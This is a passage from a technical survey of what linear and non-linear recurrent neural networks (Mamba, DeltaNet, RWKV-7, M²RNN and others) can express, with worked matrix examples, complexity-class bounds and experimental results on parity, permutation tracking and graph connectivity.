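A negative $a$ reverses the order instead. The only permutations of a finite ordered set that preserve or reverse its order are the identity and the full reversal, so one entry can count modulo 2 but not modulo 3. Two layers can count modulo 4 like a two-digit binary counter, with the second digit flipping whenever the first returns to 0. Nowak and colleagues prove that real diagonal networks in floating point can count only modulo powers of 2, at any depth.

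Complex entries remove this particular limit in exact arithmetic, since multiplying by $e^{2\pi i/3}$ turns the plane by a third of a circle.

### Parity and negative eigenvalues

Grazzi and colleagues extended the parity limit to matrices that are not diagonal. Their result concerns the eigenvalues of $A$, the numbers $\lambda$ for which some non-zero vector $v$ satisfies $Av = \lambda v$. They proved that a finite-precision linear recurrence can recognise $(11)^*$, the strings of 1s of even length, only if some layer has a transition matrix with an eigenvalue that is negative or not real. The limit applies to parity too, because $(11)^*$ is parity restricted to strings without 0s.

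With a single number as the state and the update $h \mapsto ah + 1$ for each 1, the states are:

| $a$ | States on 11111…, starting from 0 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, … approaching 2 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, … growing without limit |
| −1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … |

In the first two rows, the state moves in only one direction. With a fixed number of bits, further 1s eventually stop changing its stored value. The proof for matrices uses the Jordan form, which splits a matrix into simple blocks with one eigenvalue each, to show that the powers of a matrix with non-negative eigenvalues settle in the same way.

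With $a = -1$, the recurrence can compute parity without the added 1. It starts at $h = 1$ and multiplies the state by −1 for each 1 in the string and by 1 for each 0. On 1101 the successive states are −1, 1, 1, −1, and a negative final state means the string has an odd number of 1s.

Mamba therefore needs only a small change. Grazzi and colleagues replace an entry $s$ between 0 and 1 with $2s - 1$, which lies between −1 and 1 and adds negligible computation. After training on strings of up to 40 symbols, the best original network did no better than chance on lengths up to 256, while the best modified network made no errors.

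### DeltaNet and the swap as a reflection

DeltaNet, which Imanol Schlag and colleagues introduced in 2021, treats its state as a table of values stored under keys. For each symbol the network produces a key $k$ of length 1, a value $v$ and a writing strength $\beta$. It reads the value now stored under $k$, which is $k^\top H_{t-1}$, and moves it a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards $v$:

$$H_t = H_{t-1} + \beta k\,(v^\top - k^\top H_{t-1}) = (I - \beta kk^\top)H_{t-1} + \beta k v^\top.$$

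The transition matrix is $I - \beta kk^\top$, a generalised Householder matrix. It multiplies vectors along $k$ by $1 - \beta$ and leaves vectors perpendicular to $k$ unchanged. In the original design $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1, so no eigenvalue is negative.

Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Practical Computational Power of Linear Transformers and Their Recurrent and Self-Referential Extensions*, had already observed the resulting failure in trained networks. DeltaNet scored 97.3% on parity at the training lengths but 11.8% on longer strings, and 0% on $(aa)^*$. A version that fed its previous output back through tanh scored 100% on all of these, but the feedback makes the recurrence non-linear. Grazzi and colleagues kept the recurrence linear and doubled $\beta$, so that it ranges from 0 to 2.

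At $\beta = 2$ the matrix is a reflection, and a suitable reflection swaps two objects. For three objects, take $v = (1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ as the key. Then

$$I - 2vv^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1&-1&0\\-1&1&0\\0&0&0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which turns $(7, 4, 9)$ into $(4, 7, 9)$. The reflection reverses the difference between the first two entries and keeps their sum. With $\beta = 1$ the difference would become 0 instead, giving $(5.5, 5.5, 9)$, and the network could no longer tell which object was where.

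In the running example, the balls are numbered 1 to 5, and the state lists the number of the ball in each of the five positions. Each of the ten symbols has a key with $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ at the two positions it swaps. This single layer tracks all 120 arrangements with five numbers, whereas a one-hot encoding needs 120. In Grazzi and colleagues' experiments, a trained one-layer DeltaNet with the wider range learned the task fully, while five layers with the original range generalised only slightly beyond the training length.

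### Counting modulo 3 with two reflections

A single reflection is its own inverse, so applying it repeatedly can't track a count modulo 3. Grazzi and colleagues proved more generally that if all eigenvalues of the matrix for a 1 are real, the state of a one-layer network on a string of 1s eventually stays constant or alternates between two values. Counting modulo $m$, where $m$ is not a power of 2, therefore requires an eigenvalue that is not real. A real triangular matrix, which has only zeros on one side of its diagonal, has no such eigenvalue because its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. Products of such matrices are also triangular, so adding layers doesn't help.

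Two reflections in a row make a rotation by twice the angle between their mirrors. With $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, which are 60° apart, the product is

$$(I - 2v_2v_2^\top)(I - 2v_1v_1^\top) = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -1&0\\0&1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac12 \end{pmatrix},$$

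a rotation by 120°. If each 1 applies this matrix and the state starts at $(1, 0)$, it moves to $(-0.5, 0.87)$, then to $(-0.5, -0.87)$, and then back to $(1, 0)$. The computer has to round $\sqrt3/2$, but a version with three numbers and two swaps needs only the entries 0 and 1.

DeltaNet applies one reflection per symbol, but two layers can still count 1s modulo 3. The first layer computes the parity of the 1s so far. The second uses $v_1$ and $v_2$ alternately on successive 1s, starting with $v_1$. Its state then moves through the six corners of a hexagon, at 0°, 180°, 120°, 60°, 240° and 300°, before returning to the start. The corner gives the count modulo 6, and so also modulo 3. The theorem for several layers has to cover products of matrices because each matrix in the second layer has only real eigenvalues, but the product of the two reflections does not.

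Training results show the same division. Grazzi and colleagues tested models on modular arithmetic without brackets, using a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their best Mamba with negative eigenvalues scored 0.24, and their best DeltaNet scored 0.97.

### DeltaProduct

DeltaProduct, a 2025 design by Julien Siems and colleagues, applies several generalised Householder matrices for each symbol. The computation per symbol grows in proportion to the number of matrices.

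For automata in which every symbol permutes the states, Grazzi and colleagues give the exact number of factors needed. A permutation that moves $k$ objects can be written as a sequence of at most $k - 1$ swaps, so one layer with $k - 1$ factors can apply it. Tracking permutations of five objects takes one factor per symbol if every symbol is a swap, and four if a symbol can be any permutation. Counting modulo any number takes two factors and a state of two numbers.

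If the input describes each rearrangement with four symbols instead of one, DeltaNet can apply one factor per symbol. In ordinary text, an addition such as "+2" already takes two symbols.

### Automata that merge states

Most automata do more than permute their states. "Write 0" sends both states of a one-bit memory to the same state. In one-hot form its matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1&1\\0&0 \end{pmatrix},$$

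which lengthens the vector $(1, 1)$ to $(2, 0)$ and so has a norm of $\sqrt2$. A product of Householder matrices with eigenvalues between −1 and 1 has a norm of at most 1, so it can never equal this matrix.

A complete reset avoids the problem. The layer sets $A = 0$, which erases the old state, and lets $B$ supply the new one. DeltaProduct needs $n$ factors to produce the zero matrix, each erasing one direction. Gated DeltaNet, which Songlin Yang, Jan Kautz and Ali Hatamizadeh introduced in 2024, multiplies the DeltaNet matrix by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so setting $\alpha = 0$ erases the whole state at once.

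Merging some states while keeping others apart is harder. An automaton that remembers the first symbol of a binary string has three states, called *start*, *first was 0* and *first was 1*. Reading a 0 must merge *start* with *first was 0* but keep *first was 1* separate. Santoni proves that a single layer cannot do this if the current symbol alone selects the matrix, no matrix has a norm above 1, and the layer reaches finitely many states.

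In outline, no symbol can move two states in such a layer further apart. A difference that survives any number of further symbols must therefore lie in directions that every symbol only rotates or reflects, and these movements can be reversed. Reversing an initial 0 would put the start state among the states for a first symbol of 0, and reversing an initial 1 would put it among the states for a first symbol of 1, but it cannot be in both sets.

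A second layer solves the problem. The lower layer records whether the string has begun, and the upper layer uses this to write the first symbol and ignore all others.

Every DFA can be simulated by a cascade in which each level either permutes its states or resets them all to one state, depending on the lower levels. Grazzi and colleagues use this form of the Krohn–Rhodes theorem to prove that layers of Householder products with eigenvalues between −1 and 1 can recognise any regular language in finite precision. Their construction uses up to $|Q|$ factors per matrix and up to $2^{|Q|}$ layers, or 1,024 layers for ten states, but they conjecture that the number of layers need grow no faster than $|Q|$. Santoni's design looks up each layer's matrix using the symbol and the state of the layer below, and it needs $\ell + 1$ layers besides the first for a cascade with $\ell$ levels.

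### RWKV-7 and permutation-diagonal matrices

RWKV-7, which Peng and colleagues published in 2025, uses a less symmetrical matrix that can merge two states directly:

$$A = \mathrm{diag}(w) - \lambda\,\kappa\,(a \odot \kappa)^\top.$$

Here $w$, $a$ and $\kappa$ are vectors and $\lambda$ is a number, all depending on the symbol. With every entry of $w$ equal to 1, $\lambda = 2$ and $\kappa = (1, -1)/\sqrt2$, two choices of $a$ give

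$$a = (1, 1):\ \begin{pmatrix} 0&1\\1&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a = (1, 0):\ \begin{pmatrix} 0&0\\1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first matrix swaps the two states and the second sends both to state 2. Every function on a finite set of states is a composition of swaps and merges like these.

The transition matrix for one symbol may have to be written as a product of several matrices of the form RWKV-7 allows, but RWKV-7 applies only one such matrix per step. Merrill and colleagues solve this with four layers. The first three group the input into blocks and replace each block's transition matrices with a sequence of allowed matrices that has the same product. The fourth multiplies these together. The number of layers is the same for every automaton, whereas in Grazzi and colleagues' construction it depends on the automaton.

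Merrill and colleagues prove that four layers of DeltaNet are also enough. Both theorems cover weighted automata as well as DFAs, and assume exact fractions rather than a fixed number of bits. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* credits them with showing that fixed-precision Gated DeltaNet with eigenvalues between −1 and 1 solves every finite word problem if a fixed prefix precedes the input.

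Permutation-diagonal matrices, which Terzić and colleagues proposed in 2025, have the form $A = PD$, where $D$ is diagonal and $P$ has exactly one 1 in each column and 0 elsewhere. Despite the name, $P$ need not be a permutation, because two columns can have their 1 in the same row. The automaton's matrices $T_\sigma$ have this form with $D = I$, so a single layer with one entry per state simulates any DFA. The product of two such matrices has the same form, so hardware can combine two steps by composing two functions and multiplying $n$ pairs of numbers. Santoni's theorem does not apply, because a matrix that merges states has a norm above 1.

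| Design | Transition matrix | Swaps of five objects | Every regular language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, GLA | diagonal, entries from 0 to 1 | no | no |
| DeltaNet | $I - \beta kk^\top$ | 1 layer, if $\beta$ can be 2 | 4 layers, with exact fractions |
| DeltaProduct, eigenvalues from −1 to 1 | product of such matrices | 1 layer, 1 factor | at most $2^{\lvert Q\rvert}$ layers and $\lvert Q\rvert$ factors |
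| RWKV-7 | diagonal minus one outer product | 1 layer, if $\lambda$ can be 2 | 4 layers, with exact fractions |
| Permutation-diagonal | $PD$ | 1 layer | 1 layer |

All linear recurrences share a further limit on problems beyond the regular languages, which non-linear recurrences probably escape.

### Parity by overflow

Two papers from 2026 show that recurrences without negative eigenvalues can sometimes compute parity. Nowak and colleagues use four-bit unsigned integers, which run from 0 to 15 and then wrap round to 0. The transition matrix is the number 1 for both symbols. Reading a 1 adds 8 to the state, and reading a 0 adds nothing. The state starts at 15. The first 1 gives 23, which wraps round to 7, and the second gives 15 again. The network accepts if the state is 15.

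This is a non-negative diagonal recurrence with finite precision, which Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn's theorem excludes. However, the theorem also assumes that addition preserves order, as it does in floating point. Wrap-around addition does not preserve order. For example, 7 is less than 15, but adding 8 to each modulo 16 gives 15 and 7.

Integer arithmetic that wraps at a power of 2 allows counting only modulo powers of 2. Nowak and colleagues claim every even modulus in their abstract, but one of their corollaries rules out every modulus that is not a power of 2, including 6. They also note that integer arithmetic in machine learning often clamps large results instead of wrapping them, and clamping preserves order.

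### Parity by rounding

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* describes a Gated DeltaNet with non-negative eigenvalues that recognises $(aa)^*$. Numbers are multiples of $\tfrac{1}{25}$, and the computer rounds every product to the nearest multiple before adding. For the symbol $a$, the key is $(-\tfrac35, \tfrac45)$ and $\beta = 1$, so the matrix is

$$A = \frac{1}{25}\begin{pmatrix} 16&12\\12&9 \end{pmatrix},$$

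with eigenvalues 0 and 1. In units of $\tfrac{1}{25}$, the state alternates between $(9, 8)$ and $(10, 7)$:

| State | First entry of the next state | Second entry of the next state |
|---|---|---|
| $(9, 8)$ | 5.76 + 3.84, rounded to 6 + 4 = 10 | 4.32 + 2.88, rounded to 4 + 3 = 7 |
| $(10, 7)$ | 6.4 + 3.36, rounded to 6 + 3 = 9 | 4.8 + 2.52, rounded to 5 + 3 = 8 |

After a start symbol sets the state to $(9, 8)$, the difference between the entries shows whether the number of $a$'s is even. A symbol with $\beta = 0$ leaves the state unchanged, so the same layer computes parity on all binary strings.

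Grazzi and colleagues' theorem assumes exact multiplication inside the recurrence. Under that assumption, the state $(9, 8)$ moves to $(9.6, 7.2)$ and stays there.

The construction is fragile. Nowak and colleagues point out that integer and fixed-point implementations usually add up the products in a wider format and round once at the end. With a single rounding, $(9, 8)$ moves to $(10, 7)$ and then stays at $(10, 7)$. No choice of numbers would restore the alternation in this case. Suppose that two states $x$ and $y$ alternated, so that $y$ was the available vector nearest to $Ax$, and $x$ the one nearest to $Ay$. Then

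$$|y - Ax|^2 \le |x - Ax|^2 \quad\text{and}\quad |x - Ay|^2 \le |y - Ay|^2.$$

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling equal terms gives $(x-y)^\top A\,(x-y) \le 0$. If $A$ is symmetric with non-negative eigenvalues, as in DeltaNet, the left side cannot be negative, so it must be 0. Then $Ax = Ay$, so both states have the same successor and $x = y$. This argument covers a single layer that alternates between two states and does not establish what several layers can do.

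### Rotation from non-negative factors

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* also gives an example with exact integers and no rounding. The state is a pair of numbers $(x, y)$. Reading $a$ adds the second number to the first, and reading $b$ subtracts the first from the second, so the string $ab$ has the effect

$$(x, y) \;\mapsto\; (x + y,\ y) \;\mapsto\; (x + y,\ -x).$$

The matrix for each symbol has 1 as its only eigenvalue, but applying the product of the two matrices six times returns every vector to its starting point. Starting from $(1, 0)$, successive copies of $ab$ move the state to $(1,-1)$, $(0,-1)$, $(-1,0)$, $(-1,1)$, $(0,1)$ and back to $(1,0)$. The network can therefore recognise $(abab)^*$, which is not star-free.

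This does not contradict the parity theorem, which concerns repeating a single symbol. It drops the assumption that the matrices are diagonal, which restricts non-negative recurrences to star-free languages. If one symbol applies both factors at once, the network recognises $(aa)^*$. This is also compatible with the parity theorem, because the product's eigenvalues are not real.

DeltaNet cannot use this trick in exact arithmetic. The matrices here are not symmetric and have a norm of about 1.62. Grazzi and colleagues proved that if the Householder factors have eigenvalues between 0 and 1, every eigenvalue of their product is either equal to 1 or less than 1 in absolute value, so the product cannot sustain a rotation.

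### Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues

It is not known exactly which languages Gated DeltaNet can recognise when its eigenvalues are non-negative. With a fixed number of bits, it can recognise every star-free language, using one layer for each memory in the Krohn–Rhodes cascade, and in the rounding example it also recognises a language that is not star-free. Nobody has shown whether it can count modulo 3 or recognise all soluble languages.

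*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* leaves the question open for higher precision as well. The extra bits might remove the rounding effects and leave only the star-free languages, or they might let the network compute remainders. In the second case, a hybrid of Gated DeltaNet layers and log-precision soft attention could recognise every soluble language. Attention would add up the increments, the remainder would turn the sum into a counter's state, and Gated DeltaNet would supply the resettable memories.

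## What a non-linear recurrence adds and what it costs

Researchers often justify non-linear recurrent networks by pointing to linear ones that fail at simple state tracking. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) trained single-layer networks on parity. The linear network Mamba-2 scored 51% and a transformer 53%, while two non-linear networks, ParaGRU and ParaLSTM, scored 100%.

Negative eigenvalues let a linear recurrence compute parity. Mamba-2 lacks them, so its results on parity don't show that the task needs a non-linear recurrence. No other regular language needs one either, since a single permutation-diagonal linear layer can simulate any DFA. At fixed precision, no recurrent network can recognise a non-regular language, so non-linear networks and sufficiently expressive linear ones recognise the same languages.

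The two kinds of network still differ in how many layers they need and in what they learn in training. They also seem to differ on non-regular languages, which matter once the number of bits can grow with the input.

### Beyond the regular languages

Merrill and colleagues compared linear and non-linear recurrences in 2026 using three complexity classes:

- PNC1 contains the problems that arithmetic circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. Their gates add, subtract or multiply whole numbers, and the circuit accepts if its output is positive.
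- L contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve with working memory proportional to $\log n$, not counting the input itself.
- P contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps polynomial in $n$.

NC1 lies inside PNC1, PNC1 inside L, and L inside P. When Merrill and colleagues wrote, it was still unknown whether any of these classes differ.

Every linear recurrence is in PNC1, regardless of its matrices or number of layers. Its final state is a sum of matrix products. An arithmetic circuit can multiply the matrices in pairs in about $\log_2 n$ rounds, much as a Boolean circuit composes an automaton's transitions. Each multiplication takes a fixed number of gates because the matrices have a fixed size.

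Some linear recurrences reach this limit. Merrill and colleagues built a four-layer DeltaNet and a four-layer RWKV-7 that read a list of 3 by 3 matrices with entries −1, 0 and 1 and decide whether the top-left entry of their product is positive, which is a PNC1-complete problem. Permutation-diagonal recurrences can only solve problems in NC1.

The upper bounds for non-linear networks come from simulating them step by step on a Turing machine, which stores the current state, computes the next one and overwrites the old one. If the state takes $O(\log n)$ bits, the computation is in L, and if it takes polynomially many bits, the computation is in P.

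Merrill and colleagues showed that non-linear networks can solve the hardest problems in these classes, using a single recurrent layer whose update is a small feed-forward network with ReLU units. With log precision, this layer can hold counters and act on whether a counter is zero. With polynomial precision, it can hold stacks, as in Siegelmann and Sontag's construction. The network makes only one update per symbol, so each input to the P-complete problem ends with enough blank symbols for the network to finish.

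| Recurrence | Bits per value | Stays within | Hard problem it can solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | fixed | regular languages | swaps of five objects |
| Permutation-diagonal | polynomial | NC1 | swaps of five objects |
| DeltaNet, RWKV-7 | polynomial | PNC1 | sign of an entry in a matrix product |
| Non-linear | logarithmic | L | sorted graph connectivity |
| Non-linear | polynomial | P | P-complete problems, with padding |

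### Following a path through a sorted graph

Sorted graph connectivity is the task of deciding whether a list of arrows between numbered nodes leads from a start node to a target node. The input gives the start node, the list of arrows, and the target node. Each node has at most one outgoing arrow, every arrow points to a higher number, and the list is sorted by the node each arrow leaves. We assume that no arrow leaves the target, so any path that reaches it ends there.

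With node 1 as the start, a network can process four arrows as follows:

| Arrow read | Current node | Does the arrow start there? | New current node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 3 | 1 | yes | 3 |
| 2 → 4 | 3 | no | 3 |
| 3 → 5 | 3 | yes | 5 |
| 4 → 6 | 5 | no | 5 |

The path ends at node 5, so the answer is yes for target 5 and no for target 6. One pass is enough. When the network arrives at node 3, it has read only arrows that start at lower-numbered nodes, so it can't have missed an arrow it needs. If the list began with 3 → 5, the network would skip that arrow while at node 1 and wrongly end at node 3.

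Each number in the input is in unary, so node 3 is a run of three symbols. The network keeps the current node in a counter $S$. For each symbol in the start of an arrow, it subtracts 1 from $S$ and adds 1 to a second counter. If $S$ is then 0, the arrow starts at the current node, and the network adds 1 to $S$ for each symbol in the arrow's end. Otherwise, it moves the second counter's value back into $S$ as it reads the arrow's end. At node 3, for example, the arrow 2 → 4 lowers $S$ to 1 and then restores it to 3. Neither counter exceeds $n$ in absolute value, so log precision is enough.

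Merrill and colleagues prove that the problem remains L-complete even when the graph is sorted. Suppose an unsorted graph has four nodes and an arrow 3 → 1. We make many copies of the graph, numbering the nodes of the second copy 5 to 8, those of the third 9 to 12, and so on, and redirect every arrow into the next copy. The arrow 3 → 1 becomes 3 → 5 in the first copy and 7 → 9 in the second. All arrows now point to higher numbers, and a path through the original graph becomes a path through successive copies.

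A linear recurrence has trouble with the decision in the middle of each arrow, which depends on whether $S$ is 0, because its transition matrix can depend on the current symbol and the layers below but not on the layer's own state. If the number of nodes is bounded, the problem disappears, because the current node is then one of finitely many states and the language is regular.

Merrill and colleagues prove, without relying on a conjecture, that the state of a single linear layer cannot give the answer. But their proof uses only graphs with no arrows, where the task is to check whether two numbers are equal. A linear layer can store the difference between the two numbers, and a small output network can test whether it is 0, so we can conclude little from this result about complete networks. For several layers with feed-forward networks between them, the limit depends on the conjecture that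 some problems in L need deeper circuits than PNC1 allows.

### Merging steps in parallel

The merging of neighbouring steps that speeds up linear recurrences is called a parallel scan. Researchers often say that a non-linearity breaks the associativity a scan requires. Strictly speaking, composing functions is always associative, and the difficulty is in describing the merged step. Two linear steps merge into another linear step, but two tanh steps make

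$$\tanh\big(W \tanh(W h + u_1) + u_2\big),$$

which in general is not a single tanh step. A merged block of 1,000 such steps is just a list of 1,000 steps, and applying it takes as long as before.

The description can also grow explosively. The function $1 - |2h - 1|$, which takes two ReLU units to compute, has a graph with two straight pieces between 0 and 1. Applying it ten times gives a graph with 1,024 pieces. Some non-linear updates do merge neatly, however. Two steps of the form $\max(c, h + b)$ combine into

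$$\max\big(c_2,\ \max(c_1, h + b_1) + b_2\big) = \max\big(\max(c_2, c_1 + b_2),\ h + b_1 + b_2\big),$$

which has the same form.

With a fixed number of bits, a table that lists the resulting state for each starting state can describe any series of steps merged into one, but even a modest network could need $2^{1600}$ rows. At fixed precision, the size of this table is the barrier to running a non-linear network in parallel, and this barrier does not depend on any conjecture about circuit depth.

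When precision grows with the input, depth matters too. The table below compares depths for Boolean circuits with two-input gates, ignoring constant factors:

| Network | Depth | 65,536 tokens | 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | $\log n$ | 16 | 20 |
| Linear recurrence | $\log n \cdot \log^* n$ | 64 | 100 |
| Non-linear, log precision | $(\log n)^2$ | 256 | 400 |
| Non-linear, one step at a time | $n$ | 65,536 | 1,048,576 |

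Here $\log^* n$ is the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm to bring $n$ down to 1 or less. Merrill and colleagues give this factor as 3 for such lengths, but by the usual definition it is 4 or 5, depending on the length.

A depth of $(\log n)^2$ is the best known for L-complete problems, and nobody has ruled out shallower circuits. At these lengths, this depth is only four times that for linear recurrences, a gap that constant factors could easily outweigh. But the general construction that achieves it tabulates every state the network could be in, so the last row is a better guide to ordinary practice. With polynomial precision, no fixed power of $\log n$ is enough depth for every non-linear network, unless circuits of such depth can solve every problem in P.

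### Experiments with graphs and matrices

Merrill and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 70,000 examples containing up to 100 nodes or matrices. They tested the networks on 10,000 examples in each of three size ranges: 1 to 100, 101 to 200 and 201 to 300. Each graph in the graph task had two separate paths, and the network had to decide whether the first and last nodes were on the same path.

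All the networks were highly accurate on graphs of the sizes seen in training. On larger graphs, the non-linear network remained nearly perfect, while the transformer, Mamba, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 became much worse. This fits the theory, but is better evidence about length generalisation than about expressivity, because the theory does not predict failure at any particular size and the linear networks had weights that worked on graphs of up to 100 nodes.

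In a second task, the networks multiplied 3 by 3 matrices modulo a fixed prime. There are only finitely many possible products, so a finite automaton can compute them. A non-linear recurrence should therefore have no advantage in principle. DeltaNet, RWKV-7 and the non-linear network were all nearly perfect at the training lengths and somewhat worse beyond them. The transformer and Mamba did poorly at every length. The products do not form a soluble group, so fixed-depth transformers and diagonal recurrences cannot track them at every length if TC0 differs from NC1.

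In the third task, which used ordinary whole numbers, the networks had to decide whether the top-left entry of the product was 0. The same three networks were perfect or nearly perfect, even on longer lists. Mamba stayed well below them but improved as the lists got longer. Longer products should be harder to compute, so Mamba may have been using some regularity in the labels.

### Newton's method

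The sequential update is most limiting during training, because a transformer or linear recurrence can process all positions of a training text together. DEER, a method by Yi Heng Lim and colleagues, brings some of this parallelism to non-linear recurrent networks. It treats the states $h_1, \ldots, h_n$ as unknowns in a system of $n$ equations, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, and solves the system by Newton's method.

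The method starts with a guess for every state. It then replaces $f$ by its tangent at the guessed states, which gives

$$h_t^{\text{new}} = f(h_{t-1}^{\text{old}}, x_t) + J_t\,\big(h_{t-1}^{\text{new}} - h_{t-1}^{\text{old}}\big),$$

where $J_t$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$ with respect to the state. This is a linear recurrence in the new states, with $J_t$ as its transition matrix, so a parallel scan can solve it. With one processor per position, each iteration takes time proportional to $\log n$, as *Towards Scalable and Stable Parallelization of Nonlinear RNNs* (2024) explains.

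For the update $h_t = 1 + h_{t-1}^2/4$ with $h_0 = 0$, the iterations are:

| | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After 1 iteration | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After 2 iterations | 1 | 1.25 | 1.375 |
| After 3 iterations | 1 | 1.25 | 1.391 |

After $k$ iterations, the first $k$ states are always correct, so the method finishes in at most $n$ iterations. Taking all $n$ iterations would save nothing, so the method is worthwhile only if later states converge much sooner, as $h_3$ nearly does here.

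*Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) reports a total depth of $O((\log n)^2)$ for systems it calls predictable, roughly those in which small disturbances die out. Merrill and colleagues point out that this matches the depth they expect for non-linear networks with log precision.

Networks that imitate automata can be an unfavourable case. The derivative of a threshold unit is 0 away from the threshold, so $J_t = 0$ and a correction at one position does not reach the next position in the same iteration. If a threshold network for parity starts by guessing *even* at every position, each iteration guarantees a correct state at only one more position, so a long string can take as many iterations as it has symbols. A network that computes parity by an almost linear change of sign would not have this problem.

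Danieli and colleagues found that three iterations were enough for all their networks, and measured speed-ups of up to 665 times over simple sequential processing. They trained models with 7 billion parameters and compared their perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better). Mamba-2 reached 8.62, ParaLSTM 9.16, ParaGRU 9.19 and the transformer 9.55.

Danieli and colleagues made the recurrent weight matrices diagonal, like Mamba's transition matrices, to keep the scan practical. As a result, the units in a layer no longer interact from step to step. Each layer of ParaGRU is in effect a set of separate recurrent networks, each with a single number as its state, and only the later feed-forward layers mix their outputs. Minsky's construction requires units to interact, so it does not apply to these layers. The three synthetic tasks that Danieli and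 colleagues used included parity, but none involved rearranging objects.

*Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) objects instead that Newton's method computes the same gradients as ordinary training, so they can still vanish or explode as they pass back through every step. The paper proposes training a transformer to compress the past into a memory from which a decoder can predict the future. The recurrent network then learns only to turn each memory into the next, so it can train on all positions in parallel. A shorter sequential phase then trains it to correct its own errors.

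On a stack-tracking test, the resulting recurrent network did worse than its transformer teacher at the training lengths but much better on longer sequences. However, if TC0 differs from NC1, a fixed-depth transformer teacher cannot supply correct memories for tracking swaps of five objects at every sequence length. According to the paper, learning such tasks may also require ordinary sequential training.

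### xLSTM, FlashRNN and M²RNN

Other designs keep the sequential loop but try to make it more efficient or use it less. xLSTM, which Maximilian Beck and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines two kinds of cell. The mLSTM has a matrix state and a linear update, so it can run in parallel. The sLSTM has a non-linear update but only a vector state.

FlashRNN, by Korbinian Pöppel and colleagues, speeds up networks such as the LSTM and sLSTM without removing the sequential steps. It divides the state into blocks small enough to stay in a processor's fast on-chip memory. It processes sequences in groups of 16 to use the chip's matrix hardware, and adds padding to smaller groups. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that running only four sequences wastes 75% of the recurrent computation.

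M²RNN, their own design, combines a non-linear update with a matrix-valued state:

$$Z_t = \tanh(H_{t-1} W + k_t v_t^\top), \qquad H_t = f_t H_{t-1} + (1 - f_t) Z_t.$$

The key $k_t$, the value $v_t$ and the forget gate $f_t$ depend only on the input, so the model can compute them for all positions at once. Only the multiplication by $W$, the tanh and the gated average have to run one position at a time. If $f_t = 0$ and $k_t$ selects the first row of the state matrix, that row becomes an ordinary Elman network. Elman networks can recognise every regular language, so M²RNN can too.

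Mishra and colleagues tested state tracking on the rearrangements of three objects, training on sequences of 128 symbols and testing on up to 512. M²RNN and a GRU stayed at or above 99.5% accuracy. Gated DeltaProduct, with two Householder factors and eigenvalues from −1 to 1, was nearly perfect up to 256 symbols and then declined, although suitable weights exist for every length. Gated DeltaNet with the same eigenvalue range did not learn the task. A rotation of three objects takes two reflections, and a DeltaNet layer applies only one per symbol. The non-linear networks did better on trainability, but the test covers only a soluble group.

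Mishra and colleagues also group Gated DeltaNet with diagonal recurrences and call both no more expressive than transformers. But Gated DeltaNet's transition matrix is not diagonal, and the claim about its expressiveness could hold only for the original design, whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1. That version cannot compute parity if the arithmetic inside the recurrence is exact, though its full expressive power is unknown. With eigenvalues from −1 to 1, a single layer can track swaps of five objects, which fixed-depth transformers cannot do if TC0 differs from NC1. Mishra and colleagues say in their background section that this wider range lets the model compute parity.

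They also trained language models with 7 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for each token. The hybrids use attention in one layer out of eight:

| Model | Perplexity on Wikitext | Retrieval accuracy on real texts |
|---|---|---|
| Elman network | 17.65 | 19.4% |
| GRU | 14.80 | 25.2% |
| Transformer | 14.94 | 45.5% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 13.89 | 42.2% |
| M²RNN | 13.80 | 37.9% |
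| Mamba-2 | 13.73 | 41.8% |
| Hybrid Gated DeltaNet | 13.51 | 51.4% |
| The same, with one M²RNN layer | 13.07 | 54.2% |
| Hybrid Mamba-2 | 13.10 | 55.1% |
| Hybrid M²RNN | 13.00 | 55.6% |

Mishra and colleagues attribute the weak results of older non-linear networks mainly to their small states. In models with 410 million parameters, enlarging the state from 1,360 to 86,016 numbers reduced perplexity from 33.45 to 26.41. Adding the forget gate lowered it to 22.97. They credit the gains in the hybrids to the non-linear update, but the comparison does not isolate the update's effect. A linear layer with negative eigenvalues would be a useful control, since it can also track states that the standard layers cannot.

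M²RNN's training speed fell by two thirds as the context grew from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. Using it for a single layer of a Gated DeltaNet hybrid slows training much less, and at 16,384 tokens that model trained within 6% of the original hybrid's speed.

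## Transformers given more sequential steps

The conjectured limit on tracking swaps of five objects applies to transformers that have a fixed number of layers and answer after a single pass. A transformer can recognise every regular language if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length, or if it writes down intermediate results and reads them back.

### Eight swaps in three rounds

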